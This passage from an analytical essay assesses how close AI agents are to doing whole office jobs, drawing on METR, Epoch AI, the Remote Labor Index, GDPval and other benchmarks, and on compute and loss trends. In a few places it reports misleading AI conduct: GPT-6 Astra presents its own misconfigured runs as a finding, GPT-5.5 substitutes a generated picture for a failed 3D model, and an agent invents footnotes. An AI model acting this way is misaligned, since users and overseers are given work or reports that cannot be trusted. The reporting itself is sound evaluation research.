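Patel replied that good measures of general ability do exist, such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. He added that useful methods spread beyond their first purpose. Researchers designed the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, for translation, and developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding. His reply is stronger for AI research than for office work. A developer can use a video game to find a better learning algorithm, but not to judge whether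 a board summary is good.

### METR's tests of November 2026

The evaluator METR tested both kinds of work in its update of 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also "getting harder to measure". METR had already found that its earlier Time Horizon 1.1 suite contained few tasks the newest models couldn't do. The suite also left out most work requiring judgement. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that software had to score every task, which made the tasks less open-ended, and that none involved dealing with other agents.

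The new suite adds much longer tasks and a few that are open-ended. The main results compare models with people in three different ways:

| Test | Human comparison | Result for models |
|---|---|---|
| Long tasks with checkable results | Time a person takes, mostly estimated | The best models can complete tasks that take about a working week |
| Designing an AI evaluation that METR could use | METR staff judge whether the design is useful to them | Staff found none useful |
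| Scoring philosophical arguments | How well people score them | Worse than people |

Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the length of the checkable tasks leading models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth each year. If the trend continued, in mid-2028 models would be able to complete tasks that take a person a working year, about 50 times as long as a week's work.

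The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all off in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which the reanalysis couldn't test.

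A tenfold increase in the time people need for a task also does not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the relationship using results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rises by a nearly constant amount with each tenfold increase, which gives some support to extrapolating from longer tasks.

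The evaluation-design test resembles a professional assignment because the model must decide what is worth measuring and how to measure it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models of a year ago were "clearly below the bar". Yet METR's staff found none of the designs useful, so clearing that bar evidently doesn't make a design worth adopting. The standard is also demanding, since METR's staff design evaluations for a living, and many capable office workers would fail the same test.

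The argument-scoring test probably uses a dataset that appears in METR's September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) contains 951 critiques of written positions on subjects such as ethics, politics and decision theory. Experts rated each critique on qualities such as how central the point it attacked was to the position and how well the attack succeeded. A model scores higher the closer its ratings are to the experts'.

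In that dataset, models that are more capable in general also score better, which suggests that judgement improves along with other abilities, even though software can't check it. But using more inference compute to let a model reason at length before answering, which helps a lot with mathematics, doesn't typically help here. If scale is going to improve this kind of judgement, the gain will probably have to come from training.

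METR found a similar contrast within individual models. In its June 2026 evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 solved some of the hardest software tasks that no public model had solved before. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to aim for and which information to prioritize. METR found that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was substantially better at verifiable tasks, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

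There are too few of these tests to show a trend in judgement. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that hard-to-verify tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". This difficulty affects developers as well as evaluators.

Developers' internal records support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's models do worse on the real tasks its employees assign than on METR's original, easier-to-check tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses such data to estimate the length of real task that models complete 80% of the time, which is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

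That gap can't all be due to poor judgement, because real assignments also have unclear instructions, missing files and unreliable software. Naam's comparison relies on converting scores on a capability index into time horizons, which adds error. But according to Faisal's account of the analysis, the gap has roughly tripled since June 2026, so gains on checkable tasks have not fully carried over to real ones.

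### Whether something else can stand in for lasting learning

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, agreed with Patel that learning on the job matters but thought the gap between people and models was one of degree. In a reply to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay of June 2025, he suggested that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Reinforcement learning does much the same. Models do it worse because they are poor at judging their own work and learn less from each example. Greenblatt said they were improving at both.

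He also doubted that a lack of lasting learning was what held most agents back. In mid-2025, agents still couldn't match what a software engineer could do in three hours, usually because they got confused or were bad at acting independently. Models can now complete week-long tasks when the results can be checked, so those weaknesses explain less of what agents still can't do, at least in software. If Patel is right, the lack of lasting learning should become easier to see as the other faults disappear.

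Like Steven Byrnes, Greenblatt thought developers already had more than enough compute for a model that learned as efficiently as a person. Today's models learn less efficiently, but he expected developers to compensate by running many copies, because thousands of copies of a model can share what one of them has learned.

Regular retraining is the most direct substitute. A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, replied to Patel that developers could train the model further every week, and eventually every day, on data from its actual work, so its weights would no longer stay fixed. To do this for an accounts clerk's job, the developer would need permission to use the firm's records, a way to tell good decisions from bad ones (the feedback problem again), and a way to add new knowledge without damaging the old.

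A larger model may also need less retraining if it makes better use of what is already in its context window. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) measured how far models got through a long series of simple steps when given the plan and the knowledge they needed. Larger models completed many more steps, even where small ones were almost perfect at a single step. But once a model's own mistakes were in its context, it became more likely to make others. Greater size didn't fix this, though training models to reason before answering helped. Employees usually become less likely to repeat a mistake after seeing it, and size alone didn't produce that response in the models.

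Written notes work very well for some lessons. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun et al., 2025) left models' weights unchanged but let them keep a file of useful methods as they moved from one problem to the next. GPT-4o's success rate on an arithmetic puzzle, the Game of 24, rose from 10% to 99% after it discovered a short program that solved the puzzle and saved the code for reuse.

Such a file could also hold a clerk's knowledge that the warehouse signs off late in December, but not a sense of which clips an audience will enjoy. Patel also found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, would undo an improvement they had worked out together because its summary of the session left out the reason for it. The searchable notes in newer systems should prevent some of these losses, but the model still has to recognize when to search them.

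Evidence that skills carry over from checkable work is mixed. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) compared more than 20 models trained to reason, and most of those that had become good at mathematics had not made similar gains in other areas. In a controlled comparison using one base model and only mathematical problems, gains from reinforcement learning carried over well to other areas, whereas training the model to imitate worked solutions often damaged its other abilities. The models were far smaller than today's best, and the other areas were mostly ones that a benchmark could score, so we can infer little from the results about a model's taste or its sense of what a manager wants.

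### What would show that scale alone is enough

A developer could test the effect of scale on its own by training three models with the same methods and mix of data, each with ten times the compute of the last. All three would get the same later training, tools and way of keeping notes. They would then do the same office job for six months alongside newly hired people, and managers would grade everyone's work each month without knowing who had done it.

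If larger models started at a higher level but improved no faster, more compute would be raising their initial performance without helping them learn on the job. If they also improved faster from month to month, and the largest kept pace with the new employees, scale would be supplying the ability that Patel says is missing. The developer would also need to keep some judgement tasks, such as designing an evaluation, out of training. Scores on those tasks would have to rise with compute and reach the level of human professionals.

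A model might not need to learn as fast as a person if it started far enough ahead. One deployed with the skill of an experienced clerk could be worth using even if it improved slowly, provided the job rarely changed. But pretraining can't teach it facts about a particular firm that were never written down. It would have to learn those after deployment and still be using them months later.

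## How current agents perform on real office work

Most of the main tests of AI on office work give an agent a single assignment, then have people or software compare its output with a professional's work or a list of requirements. None of the tests lasts for months. In the second half of 2026, the best agents scored under 20% on some of these tests and over 80% on another. The tests measure success differently and cover different kinds of work, so no single score is a good guide to whether an agent could do a job.

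### Epoch AI's own work

In February 2026, Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, tried to get AI to do parts of his job. He chose three tasks that its staff had done and that he expected to be difficult for AI, and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each. He counted an agent as successful if he would have used its output, and none met that standard, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026).

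The first task was to rebuild the interactive web page for Epoch AI's GATE model, which has more than 40 adjustable parameters. Claude Code quickly made a working page, but many of its predictions were far from the real model's, and some features were missing. The second was to write an article about how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025, using data Ho supplied. Claude Opus 4.5's first draft had no graphs and skipped some of the survey's questions. Ho gave it about 40 comments over two rounds, but so many small errors remained that he would rather have rewritten the piece from scratch. The third was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch AI's website and to the newsletter service Substack, which takes him about two hours. ChatGPT's browser agent moved the main text to Substack but made up the footnotes.

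Ho gave AI an even chance of managing the web page by late 2027, the copying by mid-2028 and the article by late 2028 or early 2029. He put the article last, even though he finds writing one much easier than building the page, because good writing is hard to score and developers have less to gain from it. The US has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000, but only about 350,000 writing jobs, which pay around $70,000.

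Agents have since become better at using a computer, which was the main difficulty in the third task. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and takes about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

Epoch AI expanded Ho's experiment into its Automation Reports, first published in October 2026. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

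Epoch AI scored the models' outputs against a rubric of what it would look for in an employee's work. It considers a task ready to automate only when a model meets every item. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on average. It adds that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it.

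In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Work like this can earn a good deal of credit for a sensible question, working code and a clear write-up, but it is still unacceptable because its main conclusion is false. A manager who trusted it would publish an error, and correcting it would mean finding the faulty setting, running the experiment again and rewriting the findings, which is much of the original work.

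The models also did badly when they had to learn a standard from examples. Epoch AI gave Fable 5.1 many samples of Epoch's house style and asked it for a graphic. The graphic had so much information that its point was unclear, whereas Epoch's designer made a clean, simple chart.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) updated the results in November. No model met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The two roughly tie on Epoch AI's capability index, so a high index score doesn't guarantee good work. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes them less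 likely to improve a draft by reviewing it themselves.

The fact that models completed none of the tasks acceptably slightly understates what they can do. In October, Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and the institute now partly automates that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the test will always consist of work they can't yet do. The test is also a small sample of work from one employer, whose staff do unusually technical research.

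### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is much larger, with 240 freelance projects that clients had already paid for, in 23 fields including architecture, video and data analysis. Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, built the index with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. According to Scale AI, the median project took about 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compare the agent's files with the freelancer's, and a project counts as automated only if the agent's work is at least as good.

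In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent, Manus, automated six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Freelancers had earned an average of $287 for those six, compared with $600 across all 240. The projects that agents completed mostly involved making sounds or images from scratch, such as sound effects and logos, along with some reports and data work. Agents did badly when they had to edit a client's files or follow detailed instructions. Among the failed submissions, 45.6% fell below a professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, with faults such as videos that ended early or empty folders, and some submissions could have several faults.

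The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that, as of July 2026, Claude Fable 5 automated 15.8% of projects (38 of them), Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. The best score was more than six times as high as it had been months earlier, when Jason Hausenloy, one of the researchers, told The Washington Post (2026) that current models were "not close to being able to automate real jobs in the economy".

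Some of this gain probably came from better working conditions. The organizers gave each new model a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent reviewed each draft as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The organizers found that this review improved the results, because agents tend to overrate their own work.

Most of the output still fell short. The Center displays three of Fable 5's projects and says none would pass as finished work. One was a redesigned engagement ring that looked convincing, but an evaluator found that the prongs holding the stone were crude. GPT-5.5's failure on an architecture project was worse. The client wanted a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model, but GPT-5.5's 3D model was misshapen, so it used an image generator to make an attractive picture instead.

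At these success rates, using an agent can also cost more than hiring a person. The organizers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. A client who spent the full amount each time and discarded the failures would pay about $950 per acceptable project, nearly five times the median freelance fee, and would also have to pay someone to check the work. Higher success rates or lower prices would reduce that figure. With the same budget and a 75% success rate, it would be $200.

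On this test, longer projects were no harder for the models than short ones. METR's time horizons rest on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, which holds fairly well in software. But freelance work includes jobs that are quick for people but that models can't do, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game, and jobs that take people a long time but that models finish in minutes, such as some digital art. We therefore can't predict when agents will be able to do freelance work in general by extrapolating METR's trend.

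### Tests across many occupations

MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also found that models' success rates fell only slowly as tasks grew longer. It had workers judge how well models did on thousands of text-based tasks from across the labour market, and the models did at least a minimally sufficient job on between half and three-quarters of them. Even a model that succeeds at three-quarters of separate tasks would fail at some part of most jobs, which fits the title of Lorica's (2026) interview with the group's director, Neil Thompson, *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs*.

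OpenAI's GDPval sets a higher standard by requiring the model's work to be at least as good as a professional's. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by people who work in them. Other professionals compare the model's output with a person's without knowing which is which. When the test launched in September 2025, they judged the best model's work to be as good as the person's or better on just under half the tasks. Three months later, GPT-5.2 reached the 71% mentioned earlier. The judges preferred the person's work on the other 29%, though Epoch AI describes the result as parity with industry experts.

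A model can match an expert on one assignment without being the expert's equal at work. Florian Brand and Greg Burnham reviewed tests of this kind for Epoch AI in February 2026. They expected progress on the tests to come with greater economic usefulness, but thought the tasks were too self-contained to indicate full automation.

Agents have more to search through in Mercor's APEX-Agents, the test described earlier. Investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote its 480 tasks. The best agent completed 24% of them on its first attempt, but that was in January 2026, before the Fable and GPT-6 models, so the result is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

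SemiAnalysis released GDPx on 1 November 2026 to measure work at which the strongest models would be most valuable. SemiAnalysis and 14 specialist data companies produced its 206 tasks, which cover 11 fields, including law, finance, chip design and quantitative trading. They deliberately left out industries such as government and real estate. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score when GDPx was released, 12%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 16.4%.

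Astra leads Fable on GDPx, whereas Fable was well ahead on Epoch AI's tasks, so the ranking of the two models can depend on the mix of work tested. Both models' GDPx scores are also somewhat low because safety classifiers, programs that block requests that might be dangerous, sometimes stop them from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment. These blocks don't reflect a lack of ability, but an employer in one of those fields would face them too.

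### Why the scores differ

| Test | Work | What the score measures | Best results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Automation Reports | 11 of Epoch AI's own tasks in the first round | Average share of the rubric met | 65% (October 2026), 82% (November 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | Projects done at least as well as the freelancer did them | 2.5% (October 2025), 15.8% (July 2026) |
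| MIT FutureTech | Thousands of text-based tasks | Tasks done at least sufficiently, as judged by workers | half to three-quarters |
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations | Tasks where judges rate the output at least as good as a professional's | 48% (September 2025), 71% (December 2025) |
| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law | Tasks completed on the first attempt | 24% (January 2026) |
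| GDPx | 206 tasks in 11 specialist fields | Success on the tasks, with no partial credit in law and finance | 12%, then 19.3% (both November 2026) |

Scoring could account for much of the gap between Epoch AI's 82% and the Remote Labor Index's 15.8%, because the first gives credit for parts of a task and the second only for whole projects. Suppose a task has ten requirements and an agent has an 82% chance of meeting each one, independently of the rest. It would meet all ten only about 14% of the time. With a 65% chance on each, it would meet all ten about 1% of the time.

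Real failures aren't independent. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models may be earning their points on the easier items. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. An agent that misses the same hard requirement every time can average 82% and never produce acceptable work.

An agent that goes from meeting half the requirements to meeting nine-tenths of them has become much more useful as an assistant, but its all-or-nothing score may not change at all. For this reason, Kan and colleagues also published a version of the GDPx ranking with partial credit in law and finance, where the tasks were so hard that full marks were too rare to separate the models well. The all-or-nothing score is more relevant to whether an agent can replace an employee, because someone has to correct whatever the agent gets wrong.

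Scores also depend on how much of the problem the tester has already solved for the agent. A self-contained brief states the question and supplies what the agent needs to answer it, but in an office the most important question may be one nobody asked. Surge AI, which sells training data, built a test from 50 simulated tax cases containing 1,789 files. Its *DAYJOB* (2026) describes a client who had moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wanted to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that on either date she could still exclude up to $250,000 of her gain from tax.

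The agent didn't mention that she would lose this benefit around the end of August 2027, because an owner must usually have lived in the home for two of the five years before the sale to qualify. If the sale fell through and she took her time finding another buyer, the omission could cost her a great deal. A good tax adviser would have warned her, but a grader who checked only the question she asked would have passed the answer.

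Agents' performance also depends on the type of file involved. The tasks in the MIT FutureTech study need only text, which language models handle best. A freelance project in the Remote Labor Index may require a 3D model, an edited video or several matching designs. In one early attempt, an agent had to change the cut of the diamond in a client's picture of a ring. It ignored the picture and submitted two newly generated images, which showed two different rings. Most office workers never have to do this kind of image editing, so the Remote Labor Index probably understates how well agents would do at clerical work. Text-only tests probably overstate it, because office workers also have to use spreadsheets, slides and websites.

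Switching graders can change a result more than switching to a new model. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its overall score for four earlier models matched the human evaluators' score. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human evaluators, and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. It mostly ranked the models in the right order, so it could still track relative progress. But to catch a faked picture like the bathroom image, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect its shapes, and AI judges are bad at this for the same reason that AI workers are. OpenAI found a milder version of the problem in GDPval, where its automated grader agreed with experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other.

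### Simulated workdays

Some newer tests simulate an office day with interruptions and competing demands. ORGWorld consists of 56 simulated companies, each with nine workplace systems, a handbook of 29 documents and 15 simulated colleagues. The agent works a nine-hour day in which it answers routine requests while helping with cross-department projects, and new tasks can arrive at any time. It passes only if it meets every responsibility and does nothing the rules forbid. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 passed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon passed 55.4%. Of the 18 models tested, 13 passed fewer than 20%.

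Fable's result is impressive for an all-or-nothing test of a whole day. But if each day were an independent trial, an agent with that pass rate would pass all five days of a work week only about 16% of the time. Employees make mistakes too, and most employers would tolerate a forgotten request, but they would be less forgiving of an agent that broke a rule about payments or private records. A single pass rate doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of failure.

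*AutoBuddy* (2026) tests whether an always-on agent can find work that nobody has assigned. Software generates a company and its employees' histories, projects, email, chats, calendars and files. The agent sees one employee's workspace and must work out what needs doing and do it. Because the software also generates the company's records and rules, it can calculate the right outcome, including which facts a message should contain and who should receive it. This makes the grading reliable but limits the test to tasks that have a right answer.

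*CoworkerBench* (2026) tests agents under social pressure. In one task, the agent plays a financial analyst who must give the chief financial officer a set of slides for the board by 16:00. At 09:45, someone presses it for an answer. An agent that replies "Most likely yes" fails one of the task's nine checks, because the task required it to hold back. A test that graded only the finished slides would miss this mistake, even though a careless assurance to a colleague can do more harm than a badly designed slide.

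The simulated colleagues are the weak point of these tests. *CoworkerBench* notes that the colleagues in ORGWorld follow scripts, so they can be difficult only in ways its authors thought of. It also compares similar tests by whether their authors checked how often the simulated people departed from their instructions, and whether they ever put real people in those roles. Without such checks, an agent may fail because a simulated colleague didn't follow its instructions, or pass because one was easier to deal with than a person would be.

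### The distance to a whole job

Across these results, the best agents can do many of the tasks in an office job but not the whole job. They do acceptable work on most text-based tasks when someone has defined the task and supplied the material. Their work is acceptable much less often when the assignment is a complete project that involves unfamiliar software, scattered information or a judgement about what matters.

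How much a given score is worth to an employer depends on how long the agent's work takes to check. Suppose an employee takes four hours to write a report and a reviewer takes one hour to check it. If 75% of an agent's reports are acceptable and the employee rewrites the rest from scratch, each report takes an average of two hours of human time, half as much as without the agent. If only 16% are acceptable, the average is about 4.4 hours, more than without the agent. The break-even point in this example is 25%. It would be lower if the employee could repair failed reports instead of starting again, and higher if the agent's errors were hard to find.

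The remaining distance is hard to express as a percentage, because a job changes when AI takes over part of it. Ho expects that if agents could do all three of his tasks, he would spend his time on something else they couldn't do. For example, Epoch AI's staff prepare for podcast interviews mainly by writing questions in advance. If Claude became better at that, the scarce skill would be following the guest's answers and asking good follow-up questions. Epoch AI has no list of such tasks to test, since people often discover them only after the easier ones have been automated. Ho therefore thinks forecasts based on a fixed list of tasks will tend to predict automation too early.

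Epoch AI's tests and the Remote Labor Index also don't measure learning on the job, the ability that Dwarkesh Patel thinks models lack. An agent and a new employee could score equally on their first assignments, but one could be much more useful than the other after a year.

A failed test also has no consequences for anyone outside it. While ChatGPT's agent was copying Ho's article, its cursor hovered over the button that would have published the post, with its garbled footnotes, to more than 10,000 subscribers. The post wasn't published, and Ho was there to step in. An employer who left the agent to work alone would need to know how often it presses such buttons, whether it would notice the mistake afterwards, and who would be accountable to the readers.

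## What additional compute buys

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold between October 2025 and July 2026. Larger training runs may explain only part of that gain, because developers were also changing their data, their algorithms, the amount of reinforcement learning and how long models reason before answering. This makes it hard to estimate from the gain how many more orders of magnitude of training compute would take agents from single projects to whole jobs. The effect of compute is easiest to see in the few cases where most of these other factors stayed fixed.

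### GPT-4.5 as a test of size

GPT-4.5 is the closest thing to a clean test of additional pretraining compute, because OpenAI pretrained it on a much larger scale than its predecessors and released it without the reasoning training it had already given o1. If a whole version number meant 100 times the compute, GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much as GPT-4. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the results on two measures, pretraining loss on OpenAI's own code and Anthropic's version of the capability index.

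| Model | Reasoning training | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | yes | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | yes | 0.902 | 149 |

A loss of 0.904 means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40.5%. GPT-4.5 raised that to about 41.6% and scored ten points higher than GPT-4o on the index. Larger-scale pretraining therefore made the model more capable. But o1 gained 15.5 points over GPT-4o with no improvement in loss, which helps explain why GPT-4.5 disappointed people.

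OpenAI then put most of its effort into training after pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4, released nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5.5 only matched GPT-4.5. Yet GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval, a large gain on office tasks with hardly any improvement in predicting text.

The test probably understates the value of a larger model, because it measured GPT-4.5's ten-point gain from size before any reinforcement learning. A stronger pretrained model succeeds at more tasks from the start, which gives reinforcement learning more successful attempts to reinforce.

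### Returns to reinforcement learning

Sholto Douglas has said that OpenAI used ten times as much compute for o3 as for o1. The loss barely changed between the two models, but the index score rose by 6.5 points. By this rough comparison, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the score about two-thirds as much as the same increase in pretraining compute. OpenAI may also have improved its practice tasks, in which case the extra compute produced only part of the gain.

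Reinforcement learning was still the better use of additional compute, because it started so small. If it takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold adds only 9% to the total, whereas increasing pretraining tenfold multiplies the total by almost ten. This advantage is temporary, because once the two stages use equal amounts of compute, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total training compute.

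Progress sped up when developers began spending heavily on compute. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its capability index to April 2024, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October of that year. By 2025 several developers had trained models with much more compute than GPT-4, but these further increases in scale produced no dramatic jump. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments for expecting models to handle eight-hour software tasks by August 2025, if developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning and got very large training runs to work. The doubling time of METR's horizons fell more gradually, from about 185 days in 2024 to 135 in 2025.

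The acceleration also came at different times for different companies. LessWrong user nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), breaks the index down by developer and finds that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, but Anthropic's did not until late 2025. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI-run research. nostalgebraist suggests that it may instead have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, which had already given OpenAI the same boost. If so, each company gets the boost once, and a forecaster shouldn't expect the rate to keep doubling.

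Larger models are a third possible explanation. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots METR's chart of Anthropic's scores and finds that the scores fit a jump when the company moved from its Opus models to the larger Mythos family, followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before. The chart has too few points to choose between these explanations.

### Paying for longer reasoning

A developer can also raise a model's scores by letting it use more inference compute on each task. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that the cost of running agents has been rising exponentially as a result, and that the hourly cost of some models is approaching a human worker's. On this view, part of the apparent progress comes from higher spending, and employers won't benefit from an agent that costs more than the worker it replaces.

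Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposite view. One reader of the post suggested comparing how fast inference costs double with how fast time horizons double. Suppose one model does a one-hour task for $10 and its successor does an eight-hour task for $80. The cost per task has risen eightfold, but a person would also charge eight times as much for the longer task, so the agent is no more expensive relative to a person than before. If the successor cost $400 for the eight-hour task, Ord would be right that ability was getting more expensive.

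Even then, the high price might not last, because the cost of a fixed level of performance keeps falling quickly. If an agent could do a job today for $5,000 an hour and the cost fell tenfold each year, the same work would cost $50 an hour in two years. Ord's argument is therefore stronger evidence for a delay between the first impressive demonstrations and useful agents than for useful agents never arriving.

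### A sharp bend in OpenAI's loss

In November 2026, Pachocki published the pretraining loss of 13 models OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of the company's code. He wants developers to use loss to compare their models and to agree on safety standards. Cotra and Denain fitted two lines to the data, leaving out one unreleased model, and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4o is equivalent to about 15 months of progress at the old rate and about two months at the new one.

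The sevenfold ratio is less certain than the acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from four to ten times, depending on how METR fits the trend. Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small, and that the company may not have corrected for GPT-4o's new tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens).

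GPT-4o's new tokenizer couldn't have caused a bend two years later, but it might have made the earlier line look too flat. It tends to produce fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. If OpenAI didn't adjust for this, GPT-4o's loss looks worse than it should next to GPT-4's, which would understate progress before 2026 and exaggerate the acceleration.

The sample also contains only code. Raschka cites deciding how much code to include in the training mix as an example of the unglamorous work behind better pretraining. If a developer added more code, its model would probably get better at predicting the developer's own software but not at predicting a tax letter or a board summary.

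### How much larger runs can explain

OpenAI's chart plots loss by date, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training compute. Without such a chart, only a rough calculation is possible. On METR's fitted line, the loss fell by about 0.12 between February and November 2026. The step from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 suggests that ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 0.028.

If GPT-4o took about as much compute as GPT-4, and OpenAI's newest model took 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the most that one site could support in late 2026, then training compute increased by 2.4 orders of magnitude. That increase would lower the loss by about 0.067, so larger runs could account for a little over half of the fall in loss. They would account for less if OpenAI's run was smaller than the maximum.

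The two-year backlog of research that gw describes could account for much of the rest. The bend in the curve coincides with a model called Spud, from around March 2026, which Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition together. According to gw, GPT-6.2 came five or six months after Spud. Outside estimates are that the largest training runs take three to four months, so OpenAI had time for another large run between the two models.

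If better data and algorithms make training three times as efficient each year, two years of progress are equivalent to almost another tenfold increase in compute, which lowers loss by about 0.027. Combined with the largest possible run, that would lower loss by about 0.09, roughly four-fifths of the total fall. AI-run research might account for the rest, but the remainder is small enough that an error in one of the assumptions could also explain it. If OpenAI used a much smaller run, better methods must have contributed more, whether people or AI discovered them.

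These explanations differ on whether the loss can keep falling at the new rate. A company can work through a backlog only once, and it can't repeat a 250-fold increase in compute every nine months, but faster research might sustain the rate. Pachocki expects something like this. Lorica reports that he thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, produced partly by AI itself, could come as early as 2027.

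### Why capability scores didn't bend too

If loss measures something close to intelligence, scores on other tests should also have started rising faster in February 2026. But neither Epoch AI's capability index nor the one METR introduced in its November update shows a change in trend at that point.

METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation on 5 December, in a note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its research reports. According to Techkoll, they think models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that gains more from a long chain of reasoning scores higher even if its pretraining loss stays the same. Both indices let models write at length, so better prediction and better use of tokens both raise scores.

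This explanation fits OpenAI's record. From 2024 to 2025, its models improved mostly by learning to reason at length, while their loss hardly changed. In 2026 the loss fell quickly, and if gains from longer reasoning slowed at the same time, the index could have kept rising at its usual rate. This is still a hypothesis, and nobody has published a measure of how efficiently each model used its tokens.

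Models' capabilities have not improved seven times faster just because loss has fallen seven times faster. A forecaster who extrapolated the loss curve to predict when an agent could do office work would choose a date much too early.

### Anthropic's curve and the size of its runs

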